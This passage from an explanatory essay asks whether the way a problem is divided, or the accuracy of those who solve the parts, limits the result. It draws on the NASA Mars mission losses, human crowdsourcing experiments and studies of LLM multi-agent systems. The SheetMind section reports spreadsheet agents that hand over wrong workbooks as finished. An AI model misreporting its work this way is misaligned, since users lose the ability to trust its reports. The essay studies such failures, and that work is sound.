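The case doesn't fit perfectly. The board also mentions errors in the software's logic, and a careful programmer might have asked why the engines should respond to a signal that was a minute old. Whoever wrote the software specification from the full requirements also made a clear mistake. That was a subtask error from the level above, but a wrong split from the programmers' level. The top-level split seems to have been sound on this point, although its rule about altitude didn't mention the false signals it was meant to guard against.

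### Mars Climate Orbiter

The first of the two spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter, disappeared on 23 September 1999. JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* gives the familiar explanation that one team used English units and the other metric. This makes the loss sound like a wrong split, in which two teams exchanged numbers and nobody had settled the units.

The Mars Climate Orbiter was lost through a subtask error passed down a chain: the units had been specified, but one program didn't use them. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), a written specification required a ground program to report the effect of small thruster firings in newton-seconds. The program reported it in pound-seconds. The navigators assumed that the file met the specification, so they underestimated the effect of each firing by a factor of 4.45.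 They had aimed to pass 226 kilometres above Mars. The investigators later estimated that the spacecraft passed at 57 kilometres, and it needed at least 80 to survive. If the program had followed its specification, the navigators would have used the right thrust in their calculations.

The navigators also had clues to the error. They began using the files in April 1999 and could tell within a week that something was wrong with them. The tracking data showed little of the thrust, which acted mostly at right angles to the line of sight from Earth, but the discrepancies persisted. The navigators reported them only informally. The orbiter had been calculating the firings correctly, in metric units, and sending the results to Earth, but the navigators didn't learn of those figures until long after launch. The board thought that comparing them with the files early on might have exposed the mistake.

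The project also had some faults in how the work was divided. The orbiter fired its thrusters 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected, partly because engineers had dropped a plan to turn the spacecraft over every day and no one had told the navigation team. This loss of information between parts made the units error worse, but it probably wouldn't have been fatal by itself, because correct figures for each firing would have let the navigators account for the extra ones.

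The board published its report 23 days before Mars Polar Lander was due to land. Its recommendations included auditing all the data that passed between JPL and Lockheed Martin for compliance with the specifications. An audit like that is well suited to finding the orbiter's error, but extending it to the lander's touchdown code would probably have found nothing, because the rule the code broke was no longer in the specification.

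## Does the split limit the result? Experiments with people

Investigators can sometimes trace a single failure, like the loss of Mars Polar Lander, to the way people divided the work. A few such cases don't show how often wrong splits spoil results compared with ordinary mistakes in the parts. The claim that the split limits results is a claim about what would happen if either the split or the work on the parts improved and the other stayed the same.

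### Which improvement would help more

Suppose a splitter finds a right split with probability q, and each of n solvers answers its subtask correctly with probability p, independently of the others. If a wrong split always fails, and one wrong subtask answer is also enough to spoil the result, then

P(success) = q × pⁿ.

With 100 subtasks and a right split four times out of five, success depends on the solvers like this:

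| Solver accuracy p | Success with q = 0.8 | Success if every split were right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 29% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 72% | 90% |
| 0.9999 | 79% | 99% |
| 1 | 80% | 100% |

When solvers get 99% of subtasks right, fixing every split would raise the success rate from 29% to 37%, while cutting the solvers' error rate to 0.1% would raise it to 72%. However good the solvers are, faulty splits limit the success rate to 80%. Once solvers get 99.99% of subtasks right, making them perfect would therefore add less than one percentage point, while fixing every split would add about twenty.

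The split and the solvers limit success equally when pⁿ = q, because perfect solvers would raise the success rate to q and perfect splits would raise it to pⁿ. With these figures, that happens at a solver accuracy of about 99.78%, or one error in roughly 450 subtasks. With ten subtasks instead of a hundred, it happens at one error in about 45. So the split can be the main limit for one team but not for another with worse solvers on the same problem.

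The formula makes two simplifications that matter for reading experiments. First, it ignores that a wrong split sometimes still produces a right answer, because the combiner notices a gap or the missing part happens not to matter. If a quarter of wrong splits do, the ceiling in the example rises from 80% to 85%. Second, and harder to correct, it treats q and p as separate, but a splitter who writes clearer briefs or cuts the work into easier pieces also makes the solvers more accurate. So if a new split gives better results, the old one may have been wrong, or it may have been right but hard to carry out.

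A single success rate can't separate the two causes either. A 50% success rate on problems split into 100 subtasks could come from perfect solvers and a split that is right half the time, or from perfect splits and solvers who are right on 99.3% of subtasks. To tell them apart, an experimenter can change the split while keeping the solvers the same, or the reverse. The most direct method is to supply the correct answer to every subtask and count how many combined results are still wrong.

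Most studies of people working on divided problems were not meant to test whether the split limits the result, but AI developers still borrow from them. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023), for instance, draws on 107 papers to describe the design choices for workflows that use crowds of people or language models.

### Programming in relay

In the autumn of 2018, 103 programmers volunteered to solve mathematical programming problems in relay. Each player worked for ten minutes, then handed the code and a shared document of notes to someone who had seen none of it. The problems came from Project Euler, a website that checks answers automatically. One is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The organisers thought a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem.

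The players started 40 problems, worked on them for a total of 48 hours and solved four. The organisers made no rigorous comparison with solo work and warned that their figures didn't allow one. The average of 72 minutes per problem makes the relay look much worse than working alone, but the effort was uneven. Only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people, and the other 15 may have needed more players. The organisers concluded only that inexperienced players were probably less efficient in relay, and thought that practice might change this.

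The longest chain had 41 players, or nearly seven hours of work if everyone used the full ten minutes. They made substantial progress, but one faulty line survived to the last player. It set the first digit of a number wrongly in the program's record of digits. The organisers thought the program was too large for anyone to find the line in ten minutes. This was a subtask error, and it wasn't hidden, because every later player had the code and lacked only the time to find the mistake.

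Lost context caused more visible problems. On some problems the notes ran to ten pages, and one player recalled spending a whole turn reading them. The same player made most progress when a predecessor had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which someone can do in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. Players began to label their notes so that others knew what to skip. The project's lead organiser concluded that whoever splits a problem should first decide what each part will hand back.

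These observations suggest that a good division helps, but the experiment didn't test this. Whoever held the problem both split it and worked on it, and nobody gave some players good divisions and others bad ones. Players solved four of the forty problems. Missing context, little time, bugs and perhaps poor divisions contributed to this low rate, but nobody measured how much each mattered.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

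Ought, which had coined the term "factored cognition", then tried a design that made the division explicit. In the experiment reported in Ought (2020), an employee read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they judged at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The employee then argued *for* the claim, even if it was false, using a few subclaims and quotations supporting each one. Another person who had read the review added quotations meant to undermine each step.

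Participants who hadn't read the review judged the steps separately. Some saw a subclaim with its quotations and said how likely it was to be true. Others judged the main claim and had to assume that all its subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step, and a claim counted as true only if every step passed. In effect, the employee who built the argument was the splitter and the judges were the solvers.

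Ought analysed 49 arguments of about four steps each, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. It also tested a version in which participants saw only the claim. They did no better than chance, which showed that they couldn't guess the answer from general knowledge of films. In another, different participants saw the claim and quotations supporting it directly, with no subclaims. The method classified 55% of claims correctly with the claim alone, 65% with direct quotations and 69% with the full argument. Calling every claim false would have scored 51%.

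Even the 69% is generous, because Ought chose after seeing the data which of several judgements would decide the verdict and how high it had to be. Under two other reasonable choices, the full arguments scored 59% and 55%, and Ought called the method brittle. The scores varied because people judging the same step disagreed widely, even though the whole argument had only one to five steps. They also tended to believe what they read, giving most false claims an average probability above 50%.

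The most useful part of the report for testing the claim about splits is its examination of the method's mistakes. At one fixed setting, the method got 21 of the 49 claims wrong, accepting 9 false claims and rejecting 12 true ones. For each mistake, we can ask whether perfect judges would have avoided it.

Careful judges could have caught most of the false claims. In eight of the nine cases, judges overlooked that part of the claim had no evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The subclaims established that the review discussed the politics and that the reviewer was excited to see the film spreading, but the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history. A careful judge could have noticed that nothing linked the excitement to the politics, so this was a subtask error.

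Another claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. In the quotations they are "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which fits teenagers. Elsewhere the review makes clear that they are older (one has finished college), but the rules allowed only short quotations in reply, and none showed this. Ought describes such claims as more than 60% likely given the quotation and less than 10% likely given the whole review. A judge who finds the claim likely has judged the quotation correctly. The same words could have come from a review of a film about schoolchildren, so this is a hidden split error as defined earlier. Ought listed ambiguous or figurative evidence as a cause in three of the nine cases.

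By contrast, in nine of the twelve rejected true claims the argument itself was at fault, because its evidence was unclear, an intermediate claim was too specific, or the review made its point too indirectly for a small argument. One review describes a woman named Ruth who puts up with a racist patient, a driver belching smoke and a stranger who spoils her novel. The paragraph as a whole is favourable to the film, but no single sentence is, so a judge who sees only one is right to doubt that the reviewer liked the film.

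The method was right about 28 of the 49 claims. Perfect judges working on the same arguments would have corrected at most 8 more, giving 36, while the same judges with faultless arguments would have corrected at most 9 more, giving 37. By this rough estimate, the split and the work on the parts caused about equal numbers of errors.

I̶t̶ is easy to make too much of that balance.

Ought's staff assigned the causes by hand, often several to one argument, and in eight of the 21 cases they doubted whether the claim was clearly true or false. The causes overlap. For eight of the nine false claims that judges accepted, Ought also blamed steps that were too complex, and its remedy was to cut them into smaller ones. The judges' mistakes in those cases came partly from how the employee had divided the argument.

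The experiment compared two divisions of the same claims by showing some judges direct quotations and others subclaims. The difference between 65% and 69% was too small for Ought to tell whether the extra layer helped. Some judges of the fuller arguments also had more text to read, up to 600 characters instead of 400. The same employee chose each claim and wrote its argument, with instructions to pick claims that suited this format, so the results may not carry over to claims that someone else supplies.

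### Letting the crowd make the split

In crowdsourcing, a requester pays many strangers online to do small tasks, and usually decides beforehand how to divide the work. In *Collaboratively Crowdsourcing Workflows with Turkomatic* (2012), Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann asked whether the workers could divide it themselves. Their system, Turkomatic, offered a complex job to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace. Workers divided a job that was too large into simpler ones, others solved those or divided them again, and others merged the solutions into one result. Each level depended on the one above, so a poor early division could mislead everyone who came later. The requester could watch the plan grow, change tasks and solutions, and ask for a subtask to be redone.

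Without supervision the crowd's planning was only partly successful, and quality improved substantially when the requester intervened. Requesters could correct both the plan and the answers, so this improvement doesn't show how much the split mattered, though it is perhaps the most natural evidence to cite, since the requester knew what the job was for and the workers often didn't. If intervention doubled the success rate from 36% to 72%, for example, it could have done so by raising q from 0.4 to 0.8 while pⁿ stayed at 0.9, or by raising pⁿ from 0.45 to 0.9 while q stayed at 0.8. A test of the split alone would have let requesters edit only the plan, not the crowd's answers.

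### Ready-made workflows for experts

Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues at Stanford came closer to such a test, with paid experts instead of untrained workers. Their paper, *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, describes Foundry, a platform on which a requester builds a project out of blocks. Each block specifies the kind of expert needed, what that person receives and what they must hand on. To turn a rough sketch of an idea into a working web application, a designer makes a simple mock-up, a researcher criticises it, the designer revises it, and a developer builds a prototype, which the team then tests on users and revises.

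The experiment involved 22 experts in six teams, all working from a sketch of this kind. According to Retelny's slides on the study, some teams received the workflow, while the others had the same software but only a single 13-hour block, and organised themselves. Teams with the workflow took 13 hours and 2 minutes of work on average, against 23 hours and 47 minutes for the others. That is about 45% less, a large effect but one measured on very few teams. The slowest team with the workflow beat the fastest without it. If there were three teams of each kind, this would happen by chance one time in twenty, which agrees with the reported p-value of 0.05.

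This is the best evidence among these studies that the division of the work itself matters, because the solvers came from the same marketplace and the main difference was who had divided the job. But the study measured hours, and a team that organises itself may spend ten extra hours arriving at an equally good division. Foundry also showed the workers with the ready-made workflow the whole timeline and let them chat with one another and with the requester, who could pause the project and change the plan. Most of the errors that come from seeing only one part of the work would therefore have had a chance to surface.

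Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018), in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, viewed workflows less favourably. They used chat logs, activity records, survey answers and finished work to study how 22 workers in six teams followed the plans they were given for building web applications. The earlier experiment had the same numbers of workers and teams, and these may have been the same teams. The workflows helped people coordinate, but in many cases also kept them from adapting the plan as the work went on.

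Suppose a user test shows that nobody wants the application in the sketch. The next block in the workflow is to revise the prototype, and the developer does so competently. The division was reasonable when the requester made it but became wrong when the team learned the test result. In the formula, q falls during the project. This kind of error isn't usually hidden, because the person who ran the test knows that the plan no longer fits, but that person has no way to change it. The parents would be in the same position if the teacher had told them not to ring her.

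From this the paper concludes that complex work may be a fundamental limit of crowdsourcing by workflow. It combines the case studies with earlier research on organisations, which holds that sufficiently complex goals always require open-ended adaptation. The conclusion depends mostly on that earlier research, because evidence from six teams can show that fixed plans got in the way but not that every fixed plan must. It also concerns plans that nobody can revise, so it gives no reason to think that a split fails when whoever made it stays involved and divides the work again after each discovery.

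### Why splitters might do badly

Organisational researchers have also studied how people divide work outside experiments that have a right answer. Bernstein's lecture slides, *Crowdsourcing*, reproduce the abstracts of several of their papers. In one, Heath and Staudenmayer (2000) argue that people who organise work think more about dividing it than about putting it back together, and concentrate on single components of a closely connected whole. They add that these people communicate too little, because it is hard to imagine not knowing what one knows. If they are right, the rule for combining answers is likely to be a weak point in many splits. For example, a company might carefully choose three teams to measure three safety checks, and then simply multiply the results.

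In two laboratory experiments and the records of a software company, Staats, Milkman and Fox (2012) found that people underestimated a project's hours by more when the team was larger. People who split a problem may therefore divide it too far, because they see the benefit of adding workers more clearly than the effort of coordinating them.

When a problem is split badly, the people working on it may misjudge what caused the resulting errors. Cramton (2001) studied thirteen teams whose members worked in different places and often didn't realise how much their colleagues' information and circumstances differed from their own. She suggests that people in this position are more likely to blame a colleague's character than the situation. A team might then record a bad split as somebody's poor work, so a tally based on the team's own explanations would understate how much splits matter. Experimenters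 who sort errors by hand, as Ought did, are less exposed to this, but they still have to decide whether a confusing brief or a careless answer caused an error.

### The claim about the top-level split

None of these studies measured the effect of the first division separately from the effect of later ones. Ought's arguments had two levels at most, the Stanford workflow had one, and the relay had no fixed plan. Turkomatic let divisions build on earlier divisions, but its requesters could step in at any level. The studies do support the weaker claim that the way people divide work affects the result. The Stanford experiment measured a difference in hours between teams, and Ought's sorting of its errors gives a rough estimate of the share that came from how the work was divided.

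The formula also suggests that experiments like these were poorly suited to detecting a limit set by the split, even if one exists. Ought's judges couldn't agree about four-step arguments, and a one-line bug remained after 41 programmers had worked on it. If solvers are right 95% of the time, they get ten subtasks all right only 60% of the time, so they limit the result more than the split does as long as the splitter is right more often than that. A limit set by the split would show most clearly with solvers who make far fewer mistakes, or with answers that the experimenter knows are correct.

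## Does the split limit the result? Experiments with language models

Changing the split while keeping the solvers the same is much easier with language models than with people. A researcher can give a frozen model two different splits of the same thousand problems and compare the results without wondering whether one group of solvers was more talented.

### Changing one side at a time

A complete experiment of this kind has four conditions. In the first, the system uses its own splitter and solvers. In the second, the experimenter supplies a good split, and the system's solvers work on the subtasks. In the third, the system splits the problem itself, and the experimenter supplies the right answer to every subtask. In the fourth, the experimenter supplies both a good split and the right answers, which shows whether success was possible.

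Suppose the system solves 35% of problems by itself, 70% with a good split and 50% with perfect answers to its own subtasks. Replacing the split helps more, so the split limits the system more than the solvers do. The figures also fit the formula q × pⁿ, which assumes that splitter and solvers fail independently, because 50% × 70% = 35%. If the system had solved 45% by itself, its solvers would presumably have been better at the splitter's own subtasks than at those in the good split.

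*PAIR* (2026), a study of household robots, uses this design. In one condition, a program issues the steps of a good plan one at a time, and a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements carries them out. In another, the robot's planner chooses every step, its target and its timing, while scripted routines do the reaching and grasping. If the planner names the wrong object or omits a necessary earlier step, the script either follows the instruction as given or rejects it. It never corrects the instruction, because that would hide the planner's mistake. With the good plan and the scripts together, the robot completed all 40 episodes, so a failure in either of the other conditions points to the part the researchers had not replaced.

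The same idea works for a chain of stages. *Representation Alignment as a Bottleneck in LLM-Based Retrosynthesis Planning* (2026) studies how chemists work back from a molecule to its ingredients. It tests each stage on the correct output of the stage before, then runs the whole chain on the model's own outputs. If a stage does well on correct input but badly in the chain, the fault lies in an earlier stage. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, varies only the form of the plan and removes randomness from the model that acts on it.

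### Two splitters for one solver

Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example*, kept the solver fixed and changed how they trained the splitter. In programming by example, a user gives example inputs and outputs, and the computer has to find a program that turns each input into its output. For instance, [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] should become [14, 4]. One solution subtracts 2 from every number, keeps the positive results and doubles them.

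The splitter proposes a subgoal, the list that the next step should produce. Here a good first subgoal is [7, −1, 2, −2, −1]. The solver writes a one-step program meant to produce that list, and the system runs it. The cycle then repeats, with the new list available to later steps.

The researchers generated each problem from a program they already had, so they also had a reference split, namely the lists that this program produces along the way. One splitter learned only to imitate the reference subgoals. Another learned to imitate them and also received a reward that depended on the solver. For a proposed subgoal O, the reward is in essence

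R(O) = log P(the solver writes the correct next step, given O).

The solver stays fixed while this splitter is trained. The splitter draws a plausible subgoal, Oˢ, at random and compares it with its current first choice, Oᵍ. Training makes Oˢ more likely if R(Oˢ) − R(Oᵍ) is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Imitation alone can go wrong because it rewards closeness to the reference. In the example, the subgoal [7, 0, 2, 3, −1] agrees with the reference in three places out of five, so the imitating splitter is penalized only slightly. But no single step can produce this list, because the input contains 1 twice and a rule applied to each number can't turn one of them into 0 and the other into −1. The solver could in principle discover that its subtask is impossible, but the system never compares the program's output with the subgoal, and keeps the program anyway.

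On Deepcoder, a collection of list problems, the imitating splitter proposed exactly the reference subgoal in 79.2% of steps, and the solver-trained splitter did so in only 31.7%. Yet the solver wrote the correct step from 87.2% of the solver-trained splitter's subgoals, compared with 73.0% of the imitating splitter's. The solver also solved more whole problems with the solver-trained splitter, both on Deepcoder and on Lambdabeam, a related collection with more possible steps. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over five training runs. The last column gives the results when the solver received the reference subgoals.

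| Problems | Imitating splitter | Solver-trained splitter | Reference split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepcoder | 66.5 | 73.6 | 94.7 |
| Deepcoder, longer programs than in training | 33.3 | 40.7 | 79.8 |
| Lambdabeam | 58.5 | 64.9 | 89.6 |
| Lambdabeam, longer programs than in training | 28.5 | 32.5 | 51.3 |

The last column, the "good split" condition, shows how much the effect of the split can vary between problems for one kind of solver. With the solver-trained splitter, the system failed 26.4% of the ordinary Deepcoder problems. The reference split cut that to 5.3%, removing about four-fifths of the failures. On the longer Lambdabeam programs, it cut failures only from 67.5% to 48.7%, a reduction of little more than a quarter. Most of the Lambdabeam failures were beyond this solver even with the reference split.

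These figures probably overstate how well splitting works. A reference subgoal gives the solver the correct program's exact output at that point, and in programming by example a splitter can write such a subgoal only by solving some of the problem itself.

The reference split was also not the best one for every problem. Out of 2,000 test problems per run, the solver failed with the reference subgoals but succeeded with the solver-trained splitter's subgoals on about 63 Deepcoder problems and 110 Lambdabeam problems. Almost none of those solutions matched the reference program. In one problem, the lists [3, 7, 1, 4] and [−3, −1] have to give [6, 7]. The reference program takes five steps, four of them kinds of subtraction, and the solver couldn't follow it. With the solver-trained splitter, the solver took four steps that differed from the reference program's. It halved the second list, rounding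 down, to get [−2, −1], multiplied this by the first list to get [−6, −7], reversed the signs, and took the larger of each result and the matching number in the second list.

Zenkner and colleagues tested their explanation on a third collection, Robustfill, where each step must produce the next piece of a text from left to right. Because the order of the parts is fixed, a splitter has no alternatives, and the two splitters should do equally well. Both solved 94.1%, which makes it unlikely that the gains elsewhere came from a general benefit of the extra training.

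Feedback from the solver was not enough by itself. When the researchers removed the imitation, the splitter drifted to strange subgoals that matched the reference in only 2–9% of steps during training, and the system solved fewer than 20% of the test problems. The experiment also needs a correct program to base the reward on, which researchers have for artificial problems but not for open ones. The evidence from a larger language model is limited. With Llama-3.1-8B as splitter and solver, in a single training run, the solver-trained version solved 69 of 200 problems and the imitating version 61. The solver-trained version solved 13 problems that the imitating version missed, and missed 5 that the imitating version solved. If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least that lopsided would occur about one time in ten.

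### What makes a split good

The five-step reference split was right by the test used so far, because correct answers to its steps would have given the correct list. That test considers only the problem, though, and this split was a poor choice for this solver. How good a split is depends on who will carry it out. A perfect solver would do equally well with either route to [6, 7].

In a robot experiment, too, whether dividing the problem helped depended on the system solving it, so testing only one system would have been misleading. *Grounded World Model* (2026) reports that dividing each instruction into smaller ones raised its own system's success on test tasks from 73% to 87%. The same divided instructions lowered the success of another system, InstructVLA, from 47% to 30%. The paper attributes this fall to InstructVLA's sensitivity to instructions structured differently from those it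 was trained on.

This makes it risky to grade a splitter by comparing its plans with a reference. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) does so for a small model planning 20 tasks in a grid world. The model's plans covered 54.8% of the reference subgoals on average. They had eight steps, compared with three to four in the reference, and included instructions such as "Turn left to face the wall" in place of "go to the key". The extra steps are a defect under this score, but they might help a solver that gets lost on the way to the key.

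A split can also match the reference perfectly without improving the result. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model solve short sums either directly or by planning the steps first. With planning, it recovered all the intermediate results in the reference split, compared with 37% without planning, but it got every final answer right both ways. The sums were too easy for the split to affect the answers, though planning did produce steps that someone could delegate or check.

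*HybridFlow* (2025) proposes judging a plan both by whether it divides the problem soundly and by how well the executing models do with it. That seems right, but the second measure requires running those models and must be repeated when someone replaces them. Zenkner and colleagues note that their splitter needs retraining whenever the solver changes.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) tested whether models can tell in advance which sort of plan will suit a task. The models chose among four ways of planning, such as fixing all the steps at the start or searching among alternatives, and each task then went to a program built for the chosen way. Matching the program to the declared plan largely stopped the models from straying from it, but they still didn't reliably choose the way of planning that worked best. Giving them a few worked examples helped in some cases.

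### Planner or executor

In *Planner and Executor*, Berrayana, Heakl and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether failures came from the planner or the executor. One model, the planner, wrote a short list of hints, and another, the executor, used them to answer the question. The planner was a diffusion model, which fills in a whole passage and revises it over several rounds. The executor was an ordinary model, which writes one word after another. Whenever this pair failed a question, the researchers checked the results with an ordinary model as planner and, separately, with a diffusion model as executor. They counted a planning failure if changing the planner gave the right answer, and an execution failure if changing the executor did.

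The percentages below are therefore shares of the pair's wrong answers. ARC consists of school science questions, MMLU covers many academic subjects, DART contains mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty, and AIME is a mathematics competition.

| Questions | Planning failures (%) | Execution failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, easy | 66.7 | 28.6 |
| ARC, challenge | 56.5 | 54.6 |
| MMLU | 31.5 | 19.2 |
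| DART, level 1 | 41.5 | 43.6 |
| DART, level 2 | 21.4 | 24.1 |
| DART, level 3 | 13.6 | 16.9 |
| DART, level 4 | 11.1 | 15.8 |
| DART, level 5 | 10.1 | 5.6 |
| AIME | 2.5 | 1.0 |

Berrayana and colleagues write that most errors come from the planner. Their figures support this only weakly, since the planner's share is larger on five sets of questions and the executor's on four, often by only a few points. The two shares don't have to add up to 100%, because some wrong answers can be repaired by changing either the planner or the executor, and others by neither change. On the easy science questions, the pair got only about 19 out of 200 wrong, so one question moves the share by about five points. At the hardest DART level, roughly 84% or more of the failures weren't repaired by either change. Those questions were too hard for all the combinations, so the comparison can't divide the blame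 for them.

The method also doesn't control for luck. Many of these questions are multiple choice, and the original pair would get some of its wrong answers right by trying again. Running the same pair twice would have shown how many.

The researchers replaced the written hints with the planner's internal numerical states, passed to the executor through a small trained converter. Accuracy on the hardest DART level rose from 27% to 54%, and execution failures now outnumbered planning failures on seven of the nine sets. The planner and the executor were the same models as before, so much of what had looked like bad planning was apparently a failure to get the plan across in writing. However, the researchers trained the converter to make the executor give correct answers, so the converter may have learned to pass on the planner's own answer along with the plan.

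The executor always saw the whole question, so it could ignore bad hints. The study measures the value of advice, and its results with small models provide little evidence about solvers who see only their own part.

### Taking the split out of a phone agent

A blunter experiment removes the split. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, 2026) studies a system from the company Minitap that uses five agents to operate Android phones. One divides the goal into subgoals, one tracks them, one records what is on the screen, one decides what to do next, and one turns decisions into taps and typing.

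On 90 tasks from a benchmark called AndroidWorld, each run twice, the full system succeeded 79.4% of the time. When one agent did everything, with nearly all the other safeguards still in place, the rate fell to 53.3%, a difference of 26.1 points (95% confidence interval 16.7 to 35.6). On 62 short tasks in simple web forms, the single agent succeeded more often than the full system, 78.2% against 70.2%, though that difference could be chance (p = 0.076). Dividing the work showed no benefit on these tasks and raised the cost per task from $0.38 to $0.63.

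This experiment shows that division can matter a great deal on longer tasks, but it doesn't compare a good division with a bad one. Removing the division also changed several things at once, because the undivided agent lost the list of subgoals and had to hold the plan, the screen and the history of its actions in one context. The researchers also didn't give the undivided agent the same amount of computation. *ToMAS* (2026), summarising earlier comparisons, notes that simpler systems generally do better than teams of agents when both have the same budget.

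Favreau and colleagues then varied which model filled each role, which bears more closely on the claim about the split. With an expensive model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, in every role, the system succeeded 78.9% of the time. With a much smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, in every role except the one that decides what to do next, it succeeded 79.4% of the time. When the small model also took over the deciding role, in a version that already used cheap models elsewhere, the success rate fell to 10.0%.

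So a weak planner caused no measurable loss, while a weak decision agent made the system perform very badly. If the top-level split usually limited the result most, the reverse should have happened. There are good reasons not to generalise from this. Tasks in calendar, contacts and expenses apps probably divide in fairly obvious ways, and the planner gets another try whenever a subgoal fails. The decision agent also looks at the real screen at every step, so it can see when a subgoal makes no sense.

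### Fewer silent errors

*SheetMind*, the study of spreadsheet agents, ran 221 tasks with a single agent, and again with a manager that divides each instruction into subtasks for that agent. The system with the manager produced fewer wrong answers that looked right. If dividing work hides mistakes, one would expect it to produce more.

| Outcome | Agent alone | With a manager |
|---|---|---|
| Correct workbook | 122 | 125 |
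| Visible failure | 26 | 41 |
| Wrong workbook reported as finished | 73 | 55 |

The manager made almost no difference to the number of correct workbooks (p = 0.68). It reduced silent errors by 18, from 33% of tasks to 25%, a drop that is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.010). Most of those 18 became visible failures, in which a subtask never finished or something the task called for, such as a chart, was missing. This is an improvement for someone about to send the workbook to an accountant, because a visible failure prompts a second look.

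A plausible reason is that the system can detect when an individual subtask isn't delivered. If a teacher asks one person to arrange an entire trip, that person may forget the lunches and still report that everything is ready. If she divides the work among three people, she will notice when the one making the lunches doesn't report back.

Splitting a problem exposes assigned work that someone failed to do. The experiment didn't test splits that left out a part, and nobody is responsible for a missing part, so nobody can be seen failing to do it. With better models, visible failures also make up a smaller share of all failures. In the full system, which included a checking agent, 59% of GPT-3.5's failures were tasks that never finished, compared with 42% for GPT-5-mini and 30% for GPT-5. The share in which the workbook simply contained wrong values rose from 24% to 28% to 34%.

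Whether the manager helped depended on what the solver could do in one action. The manager raised success by 6.2 points on tasks with formulas, which take a series of steps, but lowered it by 7.7 points on pivot tables, which the solver could create with a single command. There were only 39 pivot-table tasks, however. The choice of commands mattered far more than the manager. Replacing the convenient commands with primitive ones, such as selecting and setting cells, lowered success by 47.1 points.

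### How far an early error spreads

One reason to worry about the top-level split is that an early mistake could contaminate everything built on it. OrchestraBench tests how far mistakes spread. A Claude model works through a chain of arithmetic stages, each using the result of the one before, and the researchers plant a fault near the start by altering the instructions. The fault may be a failed tool, a vague instruction, a wrong value in the context, two conflicting reports, or an agent acting too soon.

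The model recovered from every tool failure by doing the calculation itself. With a vague instruction, it reached the right final answer in 30% of runs, apparently by guessing what was meant. It never recovered from the other three faults. Retrying didn't help with these because the fault was still in the instructions.

In chains of three to seven stages, tool failures spoiled no later stages. Errors of meaning spoiled an average of 0.93 later stages in a chain of three and 4.67 in a chain of seven. When the researchers reworded the same computation as a loan approval, recovery from tool failures fell to 70%, but the three worst faults were as fatal as before.

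Much of the growth follows from the design, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Each stage needs the number from the stage before, so a wrong number that nobody corrects must reach the end, and a longer chain has more stages for it to affect. A tree of independent branches would confine the error. The experiment also used one model for every role, and a solver's mistake in an early stage would have spread as far as a splitter's. The vague instruction, the fault most like a splitter's mistake, spread less than the others, reaching an average of 3.7 stages in the longest chain.

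The most informative result comes from a further test, in which the researchers asked the model to detect and correct the fault. When it also received a trusted copy of the value from before the fault, it recovered in 67% of runs. Without that copy it recovered in 8%, no better than systems that had not been asked to correct anything. The model was equally capable in both cases, and only the information it had differed. *Global Coherence* (2026), which studies teams that are wrong even though every agent is right, reports the same pattern. Varying how the models ran didn't remove the failures, but giving an agent the missing information did. These results are what one would expect if the errors were hidden, in the sense defined earlier, at least from the agents that lacked the information.

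### Sorting failures by type

Some researchers read the records of failed runs and label what went wrong. The best-known scheme is MAST, which Mert Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they built it from more than 1,600 annotated runs of seven popular multi-agent systems. It has 14 kinds of failure in three groups. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses the scheme to classify agent runs, reports that 44.2% of failures fall under system design, 32.3% under misalignment between agents and 23.5% under verification.

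ToMAS takes the evidence behind MAST to mean that most failures come from specification and coordination, and fewer from weak underlying models. Cemri and colleagues themselves argue that better models won't be enough, because even capable people fail in a badly structured organisation. The split can explain only part of the 44.2%, because that group includes two kinds of solver error. Agents that ignore explicit task instructions account for 11.8 points and agents that act outside their role for another 1.5, which leaves at most 30.9 points for the design.

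Even that remainder is hard to interpret. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the group as ambiguous specifications, unclear roles and missing constraints, all of which a splitter could cause. The Six Sigma Agent describes the same group as including poor error handling and competition for resources, which have little to do with how the problem was divided. The verification group shows only that nobody caught an error, not where it began.

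More recent papers give reasons for caution about such counts. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per failure because causes can interact. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) makes claims about which failures occur but not how often, because its researchers couldn't fully separate the effect of the model from that of the surrounding software.

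The phone study allows a rough test of how well labels predict the effect of a change. Favreau and colleagues had two language models label the 105 failed runs of a single agent without any safeguards, and one of the researchers settled the disagreements. Only 12 failures were labeled as context management, the problem that the division into five agents was meant to solve. Repairing all 12 would have raised the success rate over 180 runs by less than 7 points, but removing the division from the full system lowered it by 26 points. The division must have prevented many failures that were labeled as something else, perhaps some of the 31 in which the agent misread the screen or the 20 in which it kept repeating an action that didn't work.

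## Which checks can find a wrong split

Sorting failures by cause helps only people who already know that something failed. Someone who gets a plausible answer to a delegated problem needs a check that could cast doubt on it. Most checks that developers build into systems that divide work examine the answers to the subtasks. Whether a check can also find a wrong split depends on what information it uses beyond what the solvers could see.

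### Repetition and voting

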